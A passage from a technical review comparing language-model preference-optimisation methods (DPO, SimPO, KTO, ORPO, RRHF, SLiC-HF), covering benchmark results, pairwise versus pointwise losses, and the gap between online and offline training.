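To show the merits of their own method, SimPO, Meng and colleagues compared it with DPO and all four methods in this report. In the two "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the two "Instruct" set-ups, they took Mistral's and Meta's existing chat models, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. They kept ORPO's full loss, including the SFT term, but started it from the same SFT models as the other methods. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

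| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

All four methods improved on the starting model, and DPO beat all four in every set-up. On Mistral, DPO's lead over the best of the four was 0.4 and 1.5 points, which could be noise. On Llama 3, the lead was 4.0 and 7.2 points.

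The four methods do not rank in a clear order. Their averages over the set-ups are 21.2 for KTO, 20.1 for RRHF, 20.0 for ORPO and 18.6 for SLiC-HF. On Arena-Hard, ORPO had the highest average of the four, and in the Mistral Instruct set-up all four beat DPO. MT-Bench hardly separated the methods, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its small size (80 questions) and to its grading each answer alone.

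In the paper's table, losses with an SFT term have lower average win rates than losses without one. The four with the term are SLiC-HF, RRHF, ORPO and CPO (roughly DPO with an SFT term and no reference model), and their averages range from 18.3 to 20.1. The five without it average between 20.5 and 30.1. This fits the evidence that ORPO's SFT term holds back a model that has already had SFT. The four losses with the term also lack a reference model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO lacks one too and has the highest average.

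RRHF normalises for length, SLiC-HF uses a margin, and SimPO does both, so removing each feature from SimPO gives some indication of what the other two methods lack. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation in the Mistral Base set-up, SimPO's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, close to SLiC-HF's. Setting the margin to zero instead lowered it to 16.8%.

The comparison was not ideal for RRHF, which was trained on only two responses per prompt, or for KTO, which was trained on preference pairs split into separate examples. The paper also does not report how much results varied across repeated training runs.

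Later papers often print a similar table, but not always from new experiments. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline extensively, but their figures for the starting models, DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO match the 2024 table to the last digit in all 84 places where the two overlap. Retraining and rejudging 28 models would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the numbers most likely come from the older paper. Their table therefore can't count as independent confirmation that KTO and SLiC-HF trail DPO. It also includes newer methods, several of which have higher reported win rates than SimPO.

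In a separate test, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including KTO and SLiC, in more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave every algorithm the same tuning budget, with three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL term and one setting specific to that algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best version of each with the SFT model.

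| Training | Win rate over SFT, TL;DR | Win rate over SFT, HH |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |

KTO was level with PPO and at least 10 points behind DPO. But this test used a version of DPO with new preferences collected during training, so its lead may be due more to fresh samples than to a better loss. Each win rate was also measured on 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time.

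SLiC did no better than SFT. It had made large gains on TL;DR in earlier tests, so the weak result may be partly due to the set-up. Spangher and colleagues did not test RRHF or ORPO.

### Scoring responses in pairs or singly

Of the four methods, only KTO scores each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether separate scoring makes a difference, and whether it matters if a loss uses odds, like ORPO, or the ratio to a reference model, like DPO. They tuned eight losses more thoroughly than most other studies have, and their experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

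Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term on its own. The other four are pointwise: APO-Zero, ASFT, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO). NCA puts each response's implicit reward through its own log-sigmoid terms. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to DPO's loss, which pull the chosen response's reward towards a fixed positive target and the rejected response's reward towards a fixed negative one.

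Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The summarisation figures are win rates on TL;DR, judged by GPT-4o. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Type | Summarisation, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 |
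| ORPO's preference term | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 |

In the 8B chat test, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. The choice between odds and a reference ratio had no consistent effect. ORPO's preference term, which uses odds, scored 1.4 points higher than DPO, but ASFT, which also uses odds, scored 2.4 points lower than NCA. In the 3B tests, the methods' scores were much closer, and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, came first at summarisation.

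Cal-DPO keeps DPO's pairwise loss and adds targets for each response. At 8B, it scored 3.6 points lower than DPO, level with NCA, whose loss is purely pointwise.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check that the grouping was not a coincidence. Eight losses can form two groups of four in 70 ways. At 8B, the split into pairwise and pointwise gave a larger difference than any of the other 69 on all four measures they tried. This gives p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can produce. The four measures come from the same trained models, so they are not four independent confirmations.

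The test also compares only the best run of each loss. In a further check that averaged each loss's three best runs, the pairwise losses still led at 8B, with averages of 25.7 to 27.1 against 20.3 to 22.8 for the pointwise losses. However, ORPO's preference term fell from first among the pairwise losses to last, so its top score depended more than the others' on finding the right settings.

SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate was also smaller in these experiments, at 0.8 points compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 Base set-up of Meng and colleagues. These experiments used a slightly newer Llama and a very wide search over DPO's β. DPO's best β at 8B was 0.003, far below the usual 0.1.

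A second set of experiments used mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked without an AI judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. On average, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise losses by less than 1 point at 7B and by about 1.5 points at 14B, where each of the four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise losses.

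The cleanest evidence comes from runs that kept the formula for scoring a response the same within each comparison and changed only how the score entered the loss. The comparisons covered three scores. One uses the odds of the response, AlphaPO's is a power function of its length-normalised probability, and the forward-KL score depends on the reference model's probability divided by the policy's.

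| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons, and the gaps were larger at 14B. But the score can also matter a great deal. With the forward-KL score at 14B, even the pairwise version reached only 28.4, lower than every pointwise loss that used odds, AlphaPO's score or DPO's ratio. So the claim that the score is secondary holds for odds compared with DPO's ratio, but not for scores in general.

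### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, their term for anything that raises or lowers the scores of both responses to a prompt together. This bias has no bearing on which response is better.

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 2.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The order is right, but both scores are above zero. A DPO-style loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), pushes the first score up and the second down with equal strength, 0.12 each, so it doesn't push their average up or down. A pointwise loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.08 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.62. The net push is downward until the two scores are on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it.

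A pointwise loss therefore makes the model learn the right level for every prompt as well as the right order. If the model has limited capacity, learning the level may leave less of it for learning the order. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the first claim for pairwise and pointwise losses in general, but the claim about capacity rests on experiments.

The main experiment used tiny neural networks that scored two artificial responses to each prompt. For half of the prompts, both responses received the same quality bonus, which left their order unchanged. Without the bonus, all losses did equally well at every network size. With it, the pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately than the other losses in networks with about three hidden units. The results overlapped in the smallest network and converged again in those with more than four units.

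They see the same pattern in the language models. On this account, the 3B chat model is too weak for the difference to show, summarisation is easy enough for any loss to succeed, and the 8B chat model falls between these extremes. The 14B mathematics results also fit. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks, the pairwise and pointwise losses both scored about 86%. On the harder MATH500, the pairwise losses scored 54% to 55% and the pointwise losses 50% to 51%.

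However, the tiny networks are only loosely comparable to language models, and an explanation that predicts no gap for both weak and strong models is hard to refute. A direct measurement of the bias in the trained Llama models partly supported the explanation. At 8B, more of the bias remained after training with the pairwise losses, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, RRHF or SLiC-HF. If the account is right, KTO should have the same weakness as the other pointwise losses. Its reference point is one number for the whole batch, so it can correct for a shift that all prompts share but not one that differs from prompt to prompt. APO-Zero, the tested method most similar to KTO, was 3.7 points behind DPO in the 8B chat test, and Meng and colleagues found KTO 2.0 to 7.2 points behind.

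RRHF and SLiC-HF compare responses in pairs, so under this account they would belong with DPO. In the 2024 table, they did no better than KTO. Pairwise scoring may help, but it doesn't make up for their other features.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead tested many losses with little tuning. The study includes about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models, all with the same code and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The models generated their own preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems, and the main measure was accuracy on its test problems.

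In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. The last column gives the p-value for the difference from DPO.

| Loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | 0.62 |
| Hinge with reference model | 49.87 | 2.43 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | below 0.0001 |

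If none of the losses truly differed from DPO and the 19 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 62%. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. At that threshold, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li points out that an earlier comparison of DPO variants, by Saeidi and colleagues, neither repeated runs nor applied such a correction.

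The losses may still differ in quality, even though none won by a significant margin. ORPO led by 4.1 points, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. With five runs per loss and such a strict threshold, the test could easily miss a real difference of this size. ORPO's lead also suggests that Li's estimate of the loss function's effect, about 1 point, is too low.

If ORPO's lead is real, its SFT term is a plausible cause. In a separate comparison at the same model size, plain SFT on GSM8K's worked solutions scored 54.4, higher than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO and close to ORPO.

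The hinge loss here differs from the one in SLiC-HF. It nearly tied with DPO, much as it did on TL;DR in the retest by Liu and colleagues.

SimPO's poor result is probably due more to its settings than to its loss. Li used a β of 0.1, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen2.5 models, the best β was 20, the highest they tried. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the gradient barely shrinks even after the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, so little stops the policy from drifting.

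Li discovered that a bug had kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed, so supposedly independent runs were identical. The bug seems to have affected this experiment too, because 12 of the 20 loss functions each had exactly the same final loss value in every run. However, accuracies vary by about 2 points between runs, which is hard to reconcile with identical final losses.

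### Rankings that change with scale

Li also trained models of four sizes with a smaller set of methods. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last place to first, and SFT fell from first place to last. Li concludes that results from models of up to 3 billion parameters don't predict which method will be best at 7 billion.

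One other difference was that Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave nearly the same results, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The format of the answers explains more of it. The figures above come from a strict test, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. This rule largely explains the dip at 3B. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% on the strict test and 62.9% on a flexible one that looks for the right number anywhere. Every trained 3B model with a flexible score did worse on that test, scoring between 40.6% and 44.3%, so training improved the format but reduced the share of correct answers.

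At 7B, the flexible test changes the order:

| Training, 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

On the flexible test, DPO comes first and SimPO is only just ahead of SFT. SimPO's rise to first place was therefore mostly due to format. SimPO trails DPO by 4 points, the same gap that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B.

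SFT falls from first to last on both tests, and KTO and DPO also switch order on both. The evidence that KTO leads at 1.5B is weak, because its lead of 2.1 points shrank to 0.7 in the five-run experiment, well within the noise. At 7B, KTO trailed DPO by 3.6 points on the strict test and 2.5 on the flexible one, but each figure effectively comes from a single run, since Li repeated the training with the corrected seeds only for smaller models.

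Still, KTO's decline fits what Gorbatovski and colleagues saw in both Llama and Qwen2.5, where pointwise losses kept up in small models but fell behind in larger ones.

The differences between methods also depend on the task. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but the same models were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. That spread is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so the MATH results can't be used to rank the methods, although Li describes them as another change in the ranking. Three tests of general reasoning gave a similarly narrow spread of 0.47 points.

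### Where the comparisons clash

The studies seem to disagree most about ORPO, but they tested it in different ways. It trailed DPO by up to 11.8 points in the 2024 table by Meng and colleagues, who applied the full ORPO loss to chat models that had already had SFT. It matched DPO in the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who removed the SFT term and tuned a β. It led by 4.1 points in the tests by Li, who trained on mathematics, where imitating a correct solution is itself a good strategy.

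A smaller disagreement is over whether the full ORPO loss works better starting from an SFT model or from a base model. Meng and colleagues report better results from the SFT model, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found slightly worse results from it. The training data may explain the difference, since only Meng and colleagues' SFT stage added a new dataset.

The independent comparisons of KTO agree more with each other than with the original paper. None found a clear advantage over DPO, and several found that KTO did worse. They don't directly refute the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured, because that lead came from training on general chat data, while Li trained on GSM8K itself.

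RRHF has the least evidence of the four. Only the 2024 table compares it with DPO, SLiC-HF, KTO and ORPO in the same setup, and that comparison uses two responses per prompt. These comparisons don't test whether a full ranked list would bring RRHF closer to DPO.

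## How much is lost by not sampling from the model during training?

In most direct comparisons, online training produces a better model than training on stored responses. The gap is under a point on broad benchmark averages in some comparisons, while in others the offline method fails completely on hard programming problems. Most of these comparisons used DPO or its close relative IPO as the offline method. A few tested KTO or RRHF, but otherwise the results apply to KTO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF only by inference.

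### The 2024 comparisons

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu and colleagues tested whether researchers had been running PPO badly. On Anthropic HH, their tuned PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.611 and SFT 0.532. When GPT-4 compared PPO's answers directly with DPO's, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. It also preferred the SFT model's answers to the RRHF model's slightly more often than the reverse, by 34% to 29%.

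The gap was much wider on programming contests. The figures below are the percentages of problems that Code Llama 34B solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions per problem on CodeContests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on stored solutions | – | – | – | 0.0 |
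| DPO on the model's own samples | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the stored solutions, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its score fell from 15.2% to zero, which looks more like a breakdown in training than a fair measure of what a model can learn from offline data. PPO also had an advantage over ordinary RLHF because its reward came from running the code against tests instead of from a learned reward model. But PPO was fragile. It solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as SFT, when trained with small batches and without the team's other adjustments.

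Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

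Both studies changed the loss along with the source of the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for online and offline training, with IPO in the main experiments. In place of human raters, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final outputs. The offline runs trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh samples from the policy.

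Tang and colleagues compared online and offline runs at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because in both the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the team had tuned settings only for the offline runs. The gap was largest on summarisation and on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

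This result is surprising because the smaller preference model learned from exactly the same labels as the offline policy. Its judgments of fresh samples therefore contain no new information about what people want, so something else must explain the gap.

### Good responses missing from the data

The loss may depend on coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent what a good policy would write. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. People would like C best and prefer A to B, but the dataset compares only A with B.

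DPO's loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that writes A 36% of the time, B 5% and C 59% has the same loss as one that writes A 88%, B 12% and C 0.4%, about 0.598 with β at 0.1. Nothing in the data favors either policy, so how often the trained model writes C depends on side effects of training on A and B.

In RLHF, the policy initially produces C about one time in ten, and the reward model scores it. If the scores for A, B and C are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, the optimal policy produces C 59% of the time. If the reward model wrongly gives C a score of −0.2, the other policy is optimal. Online training therefore selects between the two policies, but how well it does so depends on how well the reward model generalises to an answer that was not in its training data.

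Theorists usually measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x), where μ is the distribution that produced the stored responses. In the example, this ratio is infinite for any policy π that can generate C. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) recounts a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than online RLHF does. Online RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty applies to anything the policy starts to generate, whereas an offline loss restrains the policy only on stored responses.

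In a safety experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a model with DPO on preference pairs quite unlike its own answers, and only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the safe responses from that dataset before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Several rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but the resulting model was still much less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

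SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO include an SFT term, while KTO does not. This term raises the probability of stored good responses, which lowers the probability of everything else. That probably makes the policy less likely to produce nonsense, but it also makes it harder for the policy to produce an answer better than any in the data.

However, coverage can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, shuffled them and used them as an offline dataset. The offline policy then had the same coverage as the online policy, yet it barely improved on most datasets. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where its performance came close to that of online training.

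With a loss that only imitates the better response of each pair, however, training on the shuffled data matched online training. Coverage may therefore matter more for RRHF and for ORPO at its usual weights, since most of their training signal comes from their SFT terms, but none of these studies tested that.

Training on better responses didn't help much either. When Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written entirely by a fully trained online policy, the result was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked best when at least one response came from the SFT model. Closeness to the starting policy mattered more than quality, perhaps because comparing two answers the model would never write teaches it little about its own.

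### Telling responses apart without writing better ones

Tang and colleagues also used the trained policies as classifiers, checking whether each one had raised the preferred response's probability more than the other response's. Offline policies ordered 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies ordered fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the pairs had little relation to the win rate.

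A policy trained offline can learn to classify a pair by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. This lowers the loss but doesn't determine what the policy will write instead. In online training, the pairs are responses the policy currently produces, so each update moves probability between answers it might give. The pairs change as the policy changes, so it never gets good at classifying any fixed set.

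This describes the gap well but doesn't explain why learning to judge responses fails to carry over to writing them. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed slowly but did not close.

### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Swamy and colleagues think that how much is lost depends on how simple a reward can be. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR, using DPO for both online and offline training. For the online runs, they drew 25 summaries per post from the SFT model, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. This beat DPO on the original human comparisons by 10 to 12 points, and the gap hardly changed with the amount of preference data.

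Their "online" recipe samples from a frozen model before a round of training, which is close to what RRHF and the main form of SLiC-HF already do, so those two methods may get much of the benefit of online training from their initial sampling. In the retest by Liu and colleagues, training with SLiC-HF's loss on ranked samples instead of human comparisons also raised its win rate with an AI judge by about 7 points. KTO and ORPO miss this benefit if they train on other models' responses, but nothing in their losses prevents sampling and ranking responses first.

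Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training on preferences leads to the same policy as training a reward model and then optimizing against it, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They explain the gap seen in practice by arguing that judging is often easier than writing, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A simple reward model can then fit the preferences, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training has to search all policies.

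Several of their results fit this account:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, so judging summaries doesn't seem to take a large model.
- Ordinary reward models classified held-out pairs more accurately than policies trained on the same data from the same starting point.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

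They then looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to write than to judge, another round of sampling and training added at most about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. A model that could score summaries on that measure would have to know the reference summaries, and could then write them out.

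The two-word test doesn't clearly distinguish this explanation from coverage, since there are far fewer two-word summaries to cover. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage. Another of their experiments shows that the source of the pairs still matters. When the SFT model had written all the stored summaries, a first round of sampling from the same model gave no advantage over offline DPO, but a second round starting from the DPO model did give one.

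Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when a separate reward model should help. With unlimited data, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if both the policy and the reward model are expressive enough. If the policy is too limited to represent the ideal solution but the reward model is not, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and DPO can still fall short even with online sampling. If the reward model is the weaker one, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Pairing a small reward model with a large policy could therefore cancel RLHF's advantage.

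With limited data, RLHF can do better than DPO even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model designed to use few features can reach an error of about (k log d)/n. If five of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses this advantage because the reward's simple structure is lost when the reward is converted into a policy. The example is artificial, but it gives a precise version of the claim that rewards can be easier to learn than policies.

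### Probability weighting and *Humanline*

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh offer a psychological explanation and a way to make offline training behave more like online training. Ethayarajh was also the lead author of KTO, and *Humanline* adds the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, its account of how people perceive probabilities:

$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma}+(1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

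Here a is the true probability of doing at least as well as some outcome, Ω(a) is how large that probability feels, and γ is below 1 for most people. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. In a gamble with a 20% chance of \$100 and a 60% chance of \$50, the chance of winning \$100 feels like Ω(0.2), or 26%. The chance of winning at least \$50 is 80% but feels like 61%, which leaves 35% for winning exactly \$50. People therefore overweight the extreme outcome and underweight the ordinary one.

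*Humanline*, like KTO, defines the outcome as the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. It argues that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people feel the model is to produce them. Samples from the current policy roughly match that perceived distribution, which on this view is why online training works. Stored responses from a better or worse model can be far from it, but suitably filtered offline data could be just as suitable for training.

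The paper also proves that PPO's clipping is a special case of sampling according to perceived probabilities. This is weaker support than it seems, because prospect theory doesn't supply the values that produce the clipping. The proof introduces random thresholds for rejecting tokens, then concentrates them at fixed values that can be chosen to reproduce any clipping range. The paper also assumes that the curve for monetary gambles applies to generated text, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

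The method itself makes two changes to an existing loss:

- **Syncing.** Every k steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, the trainer copies the policy's weights into the reference model. With k at 1, the reference model is always one update behind.
- **Clipping.** The trainer limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. A token that has become ten times as probable counts as 4.48 times as probable and contributes no gradient. In KTO, the same limits apply to the mismatched pairs that set the reference point.

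The main test used DPO, KTO and GRPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value model. The online runs drew new samples every 32 steps. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | KTO, length-controlled | KTO, raw | GRPO, length-controlled | GRPO, raw |
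|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 18.1 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Offline with both changes | 24.8 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 25.2 | 18.1 |
| Online | 25.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 18.8 |

Online KTO's length-controlled win rate was about 1.3 times that of offline KTO, and online GRPO's was about 1.6 times that of offline GRPO. The KTO comparison is the most direct evidence that one of the four methods performs worse when trained offline. In an earlier comparison by Spangher and colleagues, online DPO beat KTO by at least 10 points, but the two methods also used different losses.

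The two changes closed the gap in length-controlled win rate for all three losses, but KTO's raw win rate rose by only 0.6 points. That left it almost 5 points behind online KTO, partly because its answers were about a fifth shorter. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the stored responses instead, the modified KTO reached a raw win rate of 20.3%, slightly above the online run.

Syncing was responsible for most of the improvement. A simpler explanation is that with a fixed reference model, the gradients of DPO and KTO shrink as the implicit rewards grow. A reference model that is always one step behind keeps those rewards small, so the gradients stay close to full strength and the policy can move further from where it started. The online runs also updated their reference model each time they drew new samples, while the ordinary offline runs kept theirs fixed, so part of the original gap may have come from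 the reference model rather than the samples. Timing also seems to matter, since copying the weights after an update, at longer intervals, worked much worse.

The stored responses must also be reasonably probable under the reference model before training. The quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token, between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than the rest. This condition was easy to meet in the main test because Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself had generated the stored responses.

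With a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, the results depended on the source of the data. The modified offline DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.3% with responses from Llama and 67.5% with responses from the smaller Gemma. Online DPO reached 66.5%. However, the offline method's raw win rate with the Gemma responses was 61.4%, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. The team calls the match with online training an empirical regularity, not a guarantee.

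Only KTO can use this technique directly, because ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF have no reference model to update and no probability ratios to clip.

### Reasoning tasks

The usual approach for mathematics and programming is now online reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. These rewards weaken the puzzle about information, because every checked sample provides new information. Long solutions also make offline training harder, because a correct and an incorrect solution may share most of their steps, which worsens gradient entanglement.

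*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi et al., 2025) measured how strongly the updates from good and bad responses oppose each other. The opposition was much stronger on pairs of solutions from the MATH dataset than on Anthropic HH, and the incorrect MATH solutions had larger gradients than the correct ones.

They then compared offline methods on a fixed set of eight solutions per training problem, sampled from the model before training. The figures are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks.

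| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| Offline policy gradient | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| Future policy approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

KTO improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 7.5 points, far more than SFT did, but didn't help the Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Neither KTO nor DPO consistently outperformed the other.

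The offline policy gradient in the table raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones, weighting each by its current length-normalised probability. An incorrect solution therefore loses influence only after training has already pushed it down, and by then the steps it shares with correct solutions may have suffered. Future policy approximation (FPA) uses a forecast of the probability instead, obtained by extending the change from the reference model to the current one:

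$$\hat\pi\ \propto\ \pi^{\,1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\lambda}$$

If a token's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 and λ is 1, the forecast is about 0.42 before rescaling, so the solution containing the token loses influence sooner. When Oh and colleagues applied the forecast only to incorrect solutions, accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 46.3% to 47.9%. When they applied it only to correct ones, accuracy collapsed to 18.6%, so the full gain depends on applying it to both.

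FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours on two GPUs, including the time to generate the data. DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score. A well-designed offline loss can therefore match online training at this level for a small model, although KTO scored 67.6%, about 5 points lower. The comparison doesn't show which method would do better in a much longer run with a larger model.

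### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Most of the benefit of sampling at every step seems to be available from sampling less often. Tang and colleagues shuffled their online data by varying amounts and saw no drop in performance until the shuffling became substantial. In the online runs in *Humanline*, sampling every 32 steps worked better than sampling at every step.

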